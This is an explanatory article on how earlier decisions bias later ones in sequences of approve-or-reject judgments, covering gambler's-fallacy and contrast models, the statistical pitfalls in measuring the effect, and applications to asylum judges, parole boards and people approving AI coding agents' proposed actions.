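# How earlier decisions bias later ones in repeated yes-or-no judgments

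## What it means for one decision to bias the next

Sequential bias in yes-or-no judgments is the influence of one decision on the next when the two cases are unrelated. It can arise whenever someone decides many cases in a row, as when an immigration judge rules on asylum claims or a bank officer reviews loan applications. A more recent example is a person approving or rejecting an AI system's proposed actions.

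Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent (a program that writes code and runs commands on its own) work on its servers, with an employee approving or rejecting each risky step. The agent asks to delete a folder of old log files. Nobody has opened the folder for a year, but one script might still read from it, so a careful employee could reasonably approve or reject the request. The employee rejects it when it arrives just after they have approved two unrelated requests, to change a colour scheme and install a spell-checker, but approves the identical request when it arrives just after they have rejected two unrelated ones.

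A single pair like this would prove very little, because people waver on doubtful cases and might answer differently on two mornings for no reason. But if the same thing happened over hundreds of such pairs, mostly in the same direction, then the order of the cases would be determining some of the decisions. That is sequential bias, and so is the opposite pattern, in which the employee keeps approving after two approvals and keeps rejecting after two rejections.

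### The terms

The employee is a *reviewer*, the person or AI model that approves or rejects each case. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores, accepts or rejects items. A *proposal* is an action or plan that an AI system submits for approval before carrying it out. The log folder is a *borderline case*, one whose merits leave the right decision in doubt. Most of the bias probably occurs in borderline cases, since a request to wipe the customer database ought to get the same answer wherever it falls in the queue.

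The *base rate* is the share of all cases that a reviewer approves. The *previous decision* is the reviewer's decision on the case immediately before the current one, and a *streak* is two or more decisions in a row in the same direction. *Negative autocorrelation* is a tendency to decide the opposite way from the previous decision more often than the cases justify, as in the two queues above. *Positive autocorrelation* is a tendency to repeat the previous decision more often than the cases justify. Both definitions include "than the cases justify" because a reviewer who rejects five bad proposals in a row is repeating a decision but doing nothing wrong.

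Studies in this field measure effects in *percentage points*, which are easy to confuse with percent. If a reviewer approves 60 percent of cases in one situation and 57 percent in another, the gap is three percentage points, although 57 is five percent less than 60.

### Why random order gives a clean test

Suppose cases arrive in random order and are independent, meaning that the quality of one reveals nothing about the quality of the next. A reviewer who looks only at the merits will then approve the same share of cases after an approval as after a rejection, and both shares will equal the base rate. If the two shares differ, something other than the quality of the cases is affecting the decisions, though the test does not identify what. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses this test to study asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

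In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who approves 60 percent of cases decides 1,000 independent cases in random order. About 600 of them follow an approval and about 400 follow a rejection.

| Previous decision | Cases | Approvals with no bias | Approvals with negative autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 360 (60%) | 342 (57%) |
| Rejected | 400 | 240 (60%) | 258 (64.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

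In the last column, the reviewer is 7.5 percentage points less likely to approve after an approval than after a rejection. In 1,000 decisions, this bias leads the reviewer to reject 18 proposals that would have passed on their merits and approve 18 that would have failed. The *reversal rate*, the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the influence of the previous decision, is therefore 3.6 percent. The total number of approvals is the same as an unbiased reviewer's, so a manager who checked only that total would not detect the bias.

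A test for this bias must account for the base rate, because a reviewer can often repeat the previous decision without being influenced by it. A reviewer who approves nine proposals in ten, purely on merit, will repeat the previous decision 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two approvals in a row, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two rejections). An equally unbiased reviewer who approves half of the proposals will repeat it 50 percent of the time.

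Real cases rarely arrive in a perfectly random order. A war can send an asylum court a surge of strong claims within a few weeks, and a judge who grants many of them in a row may be judging each one correctly. Such clumps produce repeated decisions that the cases justify, and Chen and colleagues point out that most departures from random order are likely to have this effect. Clumps can therefore hide negative autocorrelation, or be mistaken for positive autocorrelation where no bias exists.

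### How long streaks get by chance

Much of the interest in negative autocorrelation comes from a mistake people make about randomness. In lecture slides from the year before the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler’s Fallacy*, put two strings of 21 coin flips next to each other. The first is the sort of string people imagine, and the second came from real randomness:

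- Imagined: THTHTTHTHHTTHTTHHTHTT
- Real: THTHTHHHHHTHHTTTTTHHT

The imagined string is the more unusual of the two, although the real one looks rigged to many people because it has five heads in a row and, a little later, five tails in a row. The imagined string never has more than two of the same side in a row, which happens only about once in sixty attempts when a fair coin is flipped 21 times. It also switches sides more often than expected. A fair coin should switch on about half of the 20 steps, and the real string switches on exactly 10, while the imagined one switches on 14.

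Yu, Gunn and colleagues (2018), in *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness*, call this expectation of too much switching a pervasive bias. Because of it, people often judge HTHTH more likely than HHHHT, though each has a one in 32 chance.

In *Long Run Predictions*, the mathematician Mark Schilling (1994) uses repeated halving to explain why long runs are to be expected in coin tosses. In 250 tosses, there will be about 125 tails. A run of heads can begin only after a tail, except at the very start, and heads follows about half of the tails, so there are about 63 runs of heads. About 32 of these reach a second head and 16 reach a third. Further halving gives 8, 4 and 2 runs, and finally one run of seven heads or more. Schilling adds that most people, when asked to write down a random-looking sequence, are reluctant to include more than four or five of the same side in a row.

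The argument also works for a lopsided coin, which makes it useful for reviewers, since few of them approve exactly half of what they see. If each case has a chance *p* of approval and there are *n* cases, the expected number of approval runs of length *R* or more is roughly *n*(1 − *p*)*p*^*R*. Setting that equal to one and solving for *R* gives the typical longest run:

*R* = log base 1/*p* of *n*(1 − *p*)

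If a reviewer approves 80 percent of 100 independent proposals, chance predicts that the longest streak of approvals will be about 13, even if every decision is right. Yet a streak that long would make many reviewers wonder whether they had stopped reading properly, and some would start looking for something to reject.

Gamblers have lost money by making the same mistake. At Monte Carlo in 1913, a roulette wheel landed on black 26 times in a row. As the run grew, people bet more and more on red, convinced that another black was nearly impossible. But earlier spins had no effect on later ones, and the casino made several million francs that night. Schilling estimates that across all the honest roulette spins in history, perhaps half a billion, the longest run of one colour should be about 27.

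### Candidate causes

The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that after a run of one outcome, the other is more likely, even though the outcomes are independent. After approving two cases, a reviewer who holds this belief half expects the next one to be bad before looking at it.

Other causes could produce the same alternation. A *contrast effect* makes a case seem worse after a good one and better after a bad one. A reviewer with an official or self-imposed quota has fewer approvals left after each one. Someone still learning what standard to apply may take several approvals in a row as a sign that the standard is too low. A referee who wants to be fair to both sides may make up for a harsh call with a kind one. And a reviewer who understands that streaks happen by chance may still break one up because a supervisor might see it as carelessness.

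Researchers in this area have studied the causes of repetition less, but some are obvious. *Assimilation* is judging a case as more similar to the previous one than it is. *Anchoring*, or staying too close to an earlier value or verdict, can produce assimilation. A reviewer may also believe in a "hot hand" and take a recent run of good cases as evidence that the next will be good too. Several of these causes can affect the same person at once, and those with opposite effects may partly cancel out.

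### Tiredness and strictness

Tiredness and a fixed leniency or strictness are easy to mistake for the influence of the previous decision. Tiredness builds up over a shift and changes decisions according to how long the reviewer has been working, whichever way the last case went. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the model Claude, uses the term "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A fixed leniency or strictness is a high or low base rate of approval that applies to every case. Either influence can still make decisions look as if they depend on the previous one. For example, a lenient reviewer's approvals mostly follow approvals and a strict reviewer's rejections mostly follow rejections, so pooling their records without allowing for their base rates makes both appear to be copying their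 own last decision.

### Where people approve AI proposals one after another

Coding agents are the most familiar example. As of November 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code starts new agent sessions with "Manual permissions" unless the user or an organisation has chosen otherwise. Under that setting, the agent must wait for the user to approve any action that isn't automatically approved by the rules, and for terminal commands the preselected answer is to allow the action once, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in its usual configuration, works freely inside the project folder but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, those requests go to the user by default, but the user can send them to a reviewer agent instead.

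Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which the user approves most file edits, commands and network access. Anthropic's current documentation says interactive sessions now begin in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews the actions in the user's place. So the reviewer in these queues can be a person or an AI model, and the same tool can switch between the two.

The practice extends beyond programming. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent whose users can choose manual approval. They first approve a plan, then approve further sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. On certain websites, they must approve every action. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among the operations that need human oversight. It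 also lists content moderation and bulk data changes among the common uses of that oversight.

Order could matter here for two reasons, both inferred from how the tools work. Proposals come up one at a time, often in quick succession, so the person still has the last decision in mind when making the next. The tools also let many plainly harmless actions through without asking (VS Code runs common read-only commands automatically), so borderline cases should make up a larger share of what the person reviews than of the agent's work as a whole.

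The two kinds of error can also do unequal harm. In the table above, eighteen wrongful rejections balanced eighteen wrongful approvals. With an agent, a wrongful rejection usually wastes some time, whereas a wrongful approval may let the agent delete files that nobody can recover. One answer can also cover many actions. In VS Code the user can save an approval for future sessions, and a user who approves a plan in Claude Code can hand the edits that follow to auto mode in the same step. If the previous decision influenced that answer, it would also influence the later actions that the answer covers.

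Agent queues differ from the clean test because the proposals are seldom independent. They usually belong to a single task, the agent chooses their order, and a rejection often changes what it proposes next. For example, a Claude Code user can reject a plan and tell the agent what to change. If the user approves the next version, the most likely explanation is that the plan improved, so alternating rejections and approvals in a log would not by themselves be evidence of bias.

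## The proposed causes and what each one predicts

The gambler's fallacy is the easiest of the proposed causes to quantify because economics offers a simple model of it. The model shows step by step how a belief about streaks could turn an approval into a rejection. Most of the other causes would also make a reviewer alternate between approving and rejecting, so the model's predictions are useful for comparison.

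### The urn model

Rabin set out the model in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002). It starts from what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *law of small numbers*, people's habit of expecting even a small sample to look like the population it comes from. In one of their studies, students read about a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and said which had more days when over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Only 22 percent correctly chose the small hospital, where the share of boys varies more because there are fewer births each day. Another 56 percent thought there would be no real difference.

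The model treats cases as balls drawn from an urn, some good and some bad. When cases are independent, drawing them is like putting each ball back before the next draw, so the odds never change. A believer in the law of small numbers acts as if the balls are not put back. Suppose half of all cases are good, so the true chance that the next case is good is always 50 percent, and the believer imagines an urn of five good balls and five bad ones. After one good case, four of the nine remaining balls are good, so the believer puts the chance that the next case is good at 4/9, or 44 percent. After two good cases the believer's estimate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent, and after one bad case it is 5/9, or 56 percent.

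The smaller the urn, the stronger the bias. With four balls, the expected chance of a second good case after one good case drops to a third, whereas with 100 balls it is 49.5 percent, close to the correct 50. Ten is a plausible size. Rabin reports that people who made up strings of coin flips for Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu switched between heads and tails about 58 percent of the time, which corresponds to an urn of six to eight balls. In games that rewarded players for being unpredictable, the rate was only 52 or 53 percent, which corresponds to an urn of roughly 20. People don't literally imagine an urn, and the model needs a fresh one after every two draws, an assumption that Rabin calls highly artificial. Still, after reviewing the alternatives in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) preferred an explanation based on the same basic idea.

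### From expecting to deciding

A gambler has only the expectation to rely on, but a reviewer also sees the case, so Chen and colleagues add this step to the model. Their reviewer starts with the chance that the case is good, as implied by the urn, updates it using a noisy signal of the case's quality, and approves if the result reaches a threshold. The urn now lasts for three draws and holds at least six balls. The reviewer also assumes that every earlier decision was right, so an approved case counts as a good ball whatever its real quality.

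Take the urn of 10 again, with a signal strength of 0.4. This means that the signal reveals the truth 40 percent of the time and is otherwise random, with a 50 percent chance of being favourable. A good case therefore gives a favourable signal 70 percent of the time and a bad case 30 percent. Suppose the reviewer approves anything that seems at least 67 percent likely to be good, and a case arrives with a favourable signal:

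| Reviewer | Expected chance before looking | Chance after the signal, paper's formula | Chance after the signal, exact Bayes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Approve |
| Biased, after an approval | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Reject |
| Biased, after a rejection | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.74 | Approve |

The paper's formula multiplies the expected chance by 1.4 in this example (0.7 divided by 0.5). The formula is not fully normalised, because it divides by the true chance of a favourable signal. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, would divide by the chance the biased reviewer expects. With a signal strength of 0.9, the paper's formula gives an impossible probability of 1.06 after a rejection. Using Bayes' rule instead brings the two biased beliefs closer together but leaves all three decisions unchanged.

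In this example the bias can only cause unjustified rejections, because an unbiased reviewer would approve the case. With a threshold of 0.72, it would cause unjustified approvals instead, because the unbiased reviewer, at 0.70, would reject the case, while the biased one would approve it after rejecting the previous one. So the same belief about streaks can make a reviewer too strict or too lenient, depending on the threshold.

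### The model's four predictions

The most direct prediction is that decisions will tend to alternate. An approval lowers the reviewer's expectation for the next case and a rejection raises it, so some cases near the threshold get the opposite decision from the one before. Only perfect information about each case would prevent this, because the reviewer would then not need to rely on expectations.

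Reviewers with moderate base rates should alternate more than very lenient or very strict ones, even if all of them hold the belief equally strongly. In an urn of *N* balls, the expected chance of a good case is 1/(*N* − 1) lower after a good case than after a bad one, or 11 percentage points in an urn of 10, whatever the base rate. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything has few rejections to alternate with. If an approval made the next approval 11 points less likely, this would change about 5.6 percent of decisions at a base rate of 50 percent, but only 2 percent at a base rate of 90 percent.

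The effect should also be stronger after a streak. Here the details depend on where the reviewer is in the urn, and a real reviewer has no idea where one urn ends and the next begins. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the reviewer thinks the next draw is equally likely to be the first, second or third. Averaging over the three possibilities for the urn of 10 gives these expected chances of a good case:

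- after two approvals, 44.0 percent
- after a rejection and then an approval, 48.1 percent
- after an approval and then a rejection, 51.9 percent
- after two rejections, 56.0 percent

The order of decisions within a mixed pair (one approval and one rejection) matters because the next draw might be the second from its urn. In that case, only the latest decision has removed a ball from that urn.

Earlier decisions should have little effect on judgments of clear cases. In the worked example, the reviewer's final belief under exact Bayes was nine percentage points lower after an approval than after a rejection. If the signal strength were 0.9, the belief would be 0.94 after an approval and 0.96 after a rejection, both far above the threshold.

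### A graded version, and how it can produce repetition

In the urn, a case is simply good or bad. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, use a scale instead, so that an outcome can be slightly above average or far above it. Their main example is an investor following a fund's returns, but the logic carries over to a reviewer's cases. If *q*₁ is the quality of the last case, measured from the average, *q*₂ the quality of the one before it, and so on, the person expects the next case to have quality

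−*α*(*q*₁ + *δq*₂ + *δ*²*q*₃ + …)

*α* is the strength of the fallacy, and *δ* sets how slowly older cases lose their influence. From the made-up coin flips, Rabin and Vayanos estimate that *α* is about 0.2 and *δ* about 0.7. A case 10 points above average therefore makes the person expect the next to be 2 points below average, and a case 20 points above makes them expect 4 points below. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) similarly assumes that when managers interview one applicant after another, a better early applicant leads them to expect a worse one later.

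The same fallacy can also make people expect a streak to continue. In an example from Rabin, a financial analyst is equally likely to be bad, average or good, with successful investments in a quarter, half or three quarters of years. After two successful years in a row, the correct probability that the analyst is good is 64 percent. Rabin models a person who commits the fallacy as treating each year's result as a draw, without replacement, from an urn of four balls. This person puts the probability at 75 percent because they underestimate the chance of two lucky years in a row. They then put the chance of a third success at 69 percent, when the correct figure is 64 percent.

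In the graded model, people who think the underlying quality may have changed can expect short streaks to reverse and long ones to continue. A reviewer might expect a weak case after two strong ones, but conclude after eight that a better batch had arrived. Positive autocorrelation after long streaks would therefore not rule out the gambler's fallacy.

### The rival causes

A contrast effect also makes a reviewer harsher after a good case, but the size of the effect depends on how good that case was. An outstanding applicant should hurt the next applicant's chances a lot, and one who barely passed should hardly affect them, even though both were approved. It is less clear how many earlier cases reviewers use for comparison. If they compare a case only with the one just before it, two approvals should have the same effect as a rejection followed by an approval. If they also give some weight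 to the case before that, contrast could produce the same ordering after pairs as the urn does.

Assimilation and anchoring predict repetition. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, propose a rule for when to expect assimilation or contrast. They argue that people who are unsure how to turn the facts of a case into a decision use earlier cases as a guide. A loan officer who is unsure how strict to be might take the last approval as a sign that the bar is fairly low, which helps the next applicant. But if the last applicant was excellent, that approval is no evidence of a low bar, and the next applicant benefits less. The rule therefore predicts that a yes is more likely after a yes than after a no, but that, for a given previous decision, a yes is less likely the better the previous case was.

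The rule worked in their experiments. In one, people saw another person's workload and the pay that person had asked for, then stated the lowest pay they would accept for a batch of tedious tasks. They asked for more when the other person had asked for more, and for less when the other person's workload was heavier.

A reviewer with a quota counts approvals, so two recent approvals should reduce the chance of another more than one does. If only one of the last two cases was approved, it should not matter which, unless the reviewer can remember only the last decision. The quality of the previous case should not matter either, because an approval uses up one place in the quota however strong the case was.

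A judge who is still learning how strict to be reacts to the share of approvals in much the same way. A reviewer who thinks about 30 percent of cases deserve approval will become stricter after approving three out of five, and the order of those five doesn't matter unless the latest gets extra weight. The effect should also fade with experience, because a judge with ten years of decisions has little to learn from one more.

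A reviewer who breaks up streaks only to look fair to supervisors or voters should alternate just as the gambler's fallacy predicts, but only when other people can see the order of the decisions. A referee who wants to treat two sides equally should show the strongest reversals after doubtful or mistaken calls, because those are the ones the referee has a reason to make up for.

The table compares these predictions. Chen and colleagues work out how order matters under the urn model, contrast, quotas and learning. The entries for assimilation and for looking fair are inferences from the definitions.

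| Cause | Expected autocorrelation | After a mixed pair | Effect of the previous case's quality, given the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy, urn model | Negative | Latest decision counts more | None |
| Gambler's fallacy, graded model | Negative, but can turn positive after long streaks | Latest case counts more | A better case lowers the expectation for the next |
| Contrast with the last case only | Negative | Only the latest case counts | A better case makes the next look worse |
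| Contrast with the last two cases | Negative | Latest case counts more | A better case makes the next look worse |
| Assimilation and anchoring | Positive | Latest decision probably counts more | Uncertain; by Graeber and Enke's rule, a better case hurts the next |
| Quota | Negative | Order makes no difference | None |
| Learning where to set the bar | Negative | Order makes no difference, unless recent decisions get extra weight | None in the simplest version |
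| Looking fair to observers | Negative | Latest decision counts more | None if observers see only the decisions |

### Why the gambler's fallacy and contrast look alike

Mixed pairs can be evidence against quotas and learning, but they do little to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast. These two causes differ mainly in timing. Suppose a reviewer approves an excellent case and then rejects a decent one. The gambler's fallacy would lead the reviewer to expect something worse before opening the second file, whereas contrast involves no particular expectation and makes the second file seem poor beside the first. Either way, the log records an approval followed by a rejection, but not what the reviewer was thinking between the two files. The causes may also work together, as Chen and colleagues point out, since someone who expects a weak case may well see weaknesses in it.

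The last column of the table suggests testing whether the quality of the previous case still matters when the previous decision is held fixed. Chen and colleagues tried this with asylum and loan decisions and found no reliable effect of quality, which fits the urn model better than contrast. However, their measure of quality was imperfect. The previous decision may reflect how good the previous case seemed to the judge better than that measure does, in which case the apparent effect of the decision could be contrast.

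The graded model weakens the test further. In this version of the gambler's fallacy, the better one case is, the lower people's expectations are for the next. If quality had mattered, both contrast and this form of the fallacy would have explained it. The test can therefore favour the simple urn over both alternatives, but it cannot tell those two apart.

Graeber and Enke suspect that contrast is the real cause. They classified 102 economics papers on comparisons, and the asylum and loan results were the only exceptions to their rule, because in those results a previous yes made the next yes less likely. They guess that judges and loan officers were reacting to the quality of the previous case, which researchers could not fully observe, but they admit they have no evidence for this. The count of 101 out of 102 papers fitting the rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because they left out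 papers that found no significant effect and had to use their own judgment to classify the rest.

Better evidence on timing comes from settings where people reveal their expectations before they see the outcome. Rabin describes a coin-flip experiment by Gold and Hester in which students could take 70 points for certain or gamble on winning 100 with the next flip. After four reds in a row, 24 of the 29 students who needed another red to win took the certain points, compared with 8 of the 30 who needed black. Contrast cannot explain this, because the students chose before there was a new outcome to compare with the old ones.

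Other students faced the same choice after a 24-minute break, and the difference shrank to 18 out of 32 against 13 out of 29. Rabin and Vayanos add that Gold and Hester also found that people expected a reversal much less when the next flip used a new coin. So the fallacy should be weaker when a reviewer takes a long break or moves on to a different kind of case. But this does not help much to distinguish the fallacy from contrast in decision records, because contrast might weaken in the same circumstances.

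The stock market offers an example of the opposite kind. In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2017) studied earnings announcements, which companies usually schedule weeks in advance. They found that investors responded less favourably to a company's results if large companies had reported good news the day before. The company's return was 0.53 percentage points lower when the previous day's news was in the best tenth than when it was in the worst tenth. This distortion appeared only once the company had announced its own results, which points to contrast. If the earlier news had led investors to expect disappointing results from the next company, they would have marked down its shares as soon as that news came out.

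People can evidently make both mistakes, and betting on coins and trading shares are not much like working through a queue of cases. To learn which mistake a reviewer is making, a researcher could ask for a forecast before showing each case, but court and baseball records contain no such forecasts.

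## How to measure the effect without statistical illusions

Even without forecasts, a decision log can show whether the previous decision influenced the current one, if the log is analysed correctly. Some common methods make an unbiased reviewer appear to alternate between yes and no, while others make the same reviewer appear to repeat the previous decision.

### The basic regression

Chen and colleagues code each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, then estimate

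*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Here *Y*ₜ is the current decision and *Y*ₜ₋₁ the previous one. The controls are other things that could affect the decision, such as the reviewer's usual leniency, the type of case and the time of day. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the probability of approval when the previous decision was an approval instead of a rejection, with the controls held fixed. It is negative if the reviewer tends to alternate, positive if the reviewer tends to repeat, and zero if the cases come in random order and only the merits of each case matter.

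For the hypothetical reviewer in the first section, β₀ is 0.645 (the approval rate after a rejection) and β₁ is −0.075.

### From the coefficient to the reversal rate

A coefficient of −0.05 reverses fewer than 5 percent of decisions. To work out how many, Chen and colleagues assume that an unbiased reviewer would have approved the same overall share of cases, *a*. The bias raises the approval rate after a rejection and lowers it after an approval, and the two changes must cancel out for the overall share to stay at *a*. That fixes their sizes:

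- after a rejection, the approval rate is too high by −β₁*a*
- after an approval, it is too low by −β₁(1 − *a*)

Both amounts are positive, because β₁ is negative. A share 1 − *a* of decisions follow a rejection and a share *a* follow an approval, so the total is

reversal rate = −β₁*a*(1 − *a*) − β₁(1 − *a*)*a* = −2β₁*a*(1 − *a*)

With β₁ = −0.05 and *a* = 0.5, the reviewer approves 52.5 percent of cases after a rejection and 47.5 percent after an approval. Each rate is 2.5 points from 50, so the bias reverses 2.5 percent of decisions.

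The result is best read as a minimum, because a reviewer may alternate on one kind of case and repeat on another. These tendencies partly cancel out in β₁, so the formula underestimates both.

Some reversals also prevent mistakes, since they can push a reviewer who was about to err into the right answer. Where the correct decisions are known, Chen and colleagues estimate the net increase in mistakes, as a share of all decisions, as (2*γ* − 1)*R*/(1 − 2*R*), where *R* is the reversal rate and *γ* the reviewer's observed accuracy. For a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, a reversal rate of 2.5 percent adds about 1.6 mistakes per 100 decisions.

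### Differences between reviewers look like repetition

Pooling the records of lenient and strict reviewers makes them appear to repeat their own decisions, and the error can be very large. Over four years in the New York asylum court, two judges granted fewer than 10 percent of their cases, while three others granted more than 80 percent. Suppose an analyst pools the records of two judges with equal caseloads, one who approves 10 percent of cases and one who approves 80 percent, and neither is influenced by the previous case. In the pooled record, the approval rate is 72 percent after an approval and 23 percent after a rejection. This gives a coefficient of about +0.49, when the true effect is zero.

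Much smaller differences between reviewers also bias the estimate. If their base rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50 percent, pooling their decisions adds about 4 points to the coefficient, nearly enough to cancel a true effect of −5 points. A single reviewer who gradually becomes stricter over a year causes the same kind of error, because most of the approvals then fall near the start of the log.

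### Short series look like alternation

The usual remedy is to give each reviewer a *fixed effect*, which means comparing every decision with that reviewer's own average. This works well for long series but overcorrects in short ones, because the average includes the decisions being studied. If a reviewer approved five cases out of ten and one of those five was the previous decision, only four approvals are left among the other nine decisions. The current decision is then more likely to be a rejection than an approval, even if the reviewer flipped a coin each time.

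A similar problem arises when the cases themselves come from a fixed set. Suppose an experimenter shuffles *n* files, *K* of which are good. After a good file, *K* − 1 of the remaining *n* − 1 files are good, and after a bad file, *K* of them are. The difference in the chance that the next file is good is

(*K* − 1)/(*n* − 1) − *K*/(*n* − 1) = −1/(*n* − 1)

This is the same 11-point gap for a set of ten as in Rabin's imaginary urn, but here the files really are drawn without replacement, so a reviewer who judges every file correctly will alternate more often than chance without being biased. A less accurate reviewer shows a smaller gap. If half of the ten files are good, someone who approves 70 percent of the good files and 30 percent of the bad ones would show a gap of less than 2 points. An analyst can remove the gap by controlling for whether the current file is good. This check is needed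 for both balanced loan sessions and shuffled batches for AI judges.

When decisions are independent, fixed effects create an average gap of the same size, −1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of decisions per reviewer. The gap is a negligible 0.2 percentage points for judges with 500 decisions each, but 5 points for people who have each answered 21 requests from a coding agent, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real bias.

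Chen and colleagues mostly avoid fixed effects. Instead, they control for the reviewer's average over all decisions except the current one. If decisions are independent and each reviewer's base rate is stable, this removes the false repetition without creating false alternation. They also control for the number of approvals among the last few decisions to allow for gradual changes in leniency, although so few decisions give only a rough measure of it.

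Controlling for recent approvals also changes what β₁ means. It now compares reviewers who have approved the same number of recent cases, say three of the last five, but differ in whether they approved the latest one. Chen and colleagues tried fixed effects as a check and got similar but slightly more negative results, as expected from the arithmetic.

### Averaging within short sequences

False alternation can also come from the way an analyst takes an average. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, imagine a researcher who flips a fair coin and, after each head, writes down the result of the next flip. Most people would expect half of the results on the paper to be heads, on average. With three flips, there are eight equally likely sequences:

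| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | none |
| TTH | none | none |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences have a share, and their average is 5/12, or about 42 percent, even though the coin is fair and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average is too low because it weights every sequence equally, so the two heads in the HHH row count no more than the single tail in the HTT row. Miller and Sanjurjo call this *streak selection bias*.

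An analyst would make this error by dividing a log into sessions, calculating the gap between approval rates within each session, and averaging the gaps. With ten decisions per session, an unbiased reviewer would seem 11 percentage points less likely to approve after an approval than after a rejection. This gap is again −1/(*n* − 1), and Miller and Sanjurjo trace this form of the bias to the same logic of drawing without replacement.

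The bias is usually larger for longer streaks. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is only 35 percent.

This bias helped to produce a famous result in psychology. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 college basketball players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. On average, the players made 49 percent of shots after at least three hits in a row and 45 percent after at least three misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. But because of the bias, players with a constant chance of scoring would have appeared to shoot about 8 points worse after hits than after misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, and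 19 of the 25 players with enough data shot better after hits. The bias had hidden a real tendency for hits to follow hits. In a log of approvals, an analyst might mistake the same bias for the gambler's fallacy.

Pooling all the decisions that follow an approval, instead of averaging session by session, largely solves this problem but lets differences between reviewers create false repetition again. A *permutation test* avoids both problems. The analyst shuffles the decisions within each reviewer's record thousands of times, calculates the gap each time, and checks whether the real gap is unusual compared with the shuffled ones. The same statistical illusion affects the shuffled and real decisions, so it cannot distort the comparison. But the test assumes that every order was equally likely, so a clump of strong cases could still produce a misleading result.

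### Effects from two decisions back

When researchers measure how far back the influence goes, a real effect of the last trial can look like an effect of older ones. In perception experiments, people's judgments tend to be pulled towards what they saw or answered just before, which psychologists call *serial dependence*. If each answer is pulled towards the one before it, the trial two back will seem to influence the current answer directly.

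In *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026) simulated series of 1,000 trials in which only the immediately preceding answer had any influence. They then ran the standard test for an effect of the stimulus from two trials earlier. Under the least favourable settings, the test found this non-existent effect in 65 percent of the series. When they first removed the influence of the previous answer, the false-alarm rate fell to between 6 and 8 percent, close to the 5 percent the test should produce.

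Esposito and colleagues then applied this correction to a well-known experiment in which four people reproduced the angle of a pattern on a screen. The apparent pull from two trials back shrank from 0.90 degrees to 0.42 and was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the older trial had no effect, because the new margin of error, −1.11 to 1.96, includes the original estimate. The researchers warn that the result does not rule out such effects in general.

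In yes-or-no decisions the distortion should be much smaller. If an approval makes the next approval 5 percentage points less likely and nothing else links the decisions, it makes the approval after that only a quarter of a percentage point more likely (0.05 × 0.05). Chen and colleagues also guard against the problem in their test for streaks by including the last two decisions in the same regression. The regression estimates separate coefficients for two approvals, a rejection followed by an approval, and an approval followed by a rejection, each compared with two rejections.

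### When the order is not random: Israeli parole hearings

None of these corrections helps if the order of the cases is related to their merits in a way the analyst has missed. The best-known dispute about this problem concerns tiredness and hunger rather than the previous decision, but it depends on the same assumption about order.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, whose two daily food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. They argued that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits, because it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited where they could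 not follow the proceedings. The judges chose when to take a break, but without knowing the details of the next case.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected the same year. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and court and prison staff, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer.

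This could explain only part of the decline. Even if every prisoner without a lawyer had gone last, the success rate would have fallen from 35 percent to 15, whereas it actually fell from 65 percent to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

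Glöckner also showed that a decline could appear even if the cases came up in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits but will not start one that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12 percent of the favourable ones. The last cases in a session are therefore mostly refusals, and the postponed cases, which are more often favourable, open the next session. The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one.

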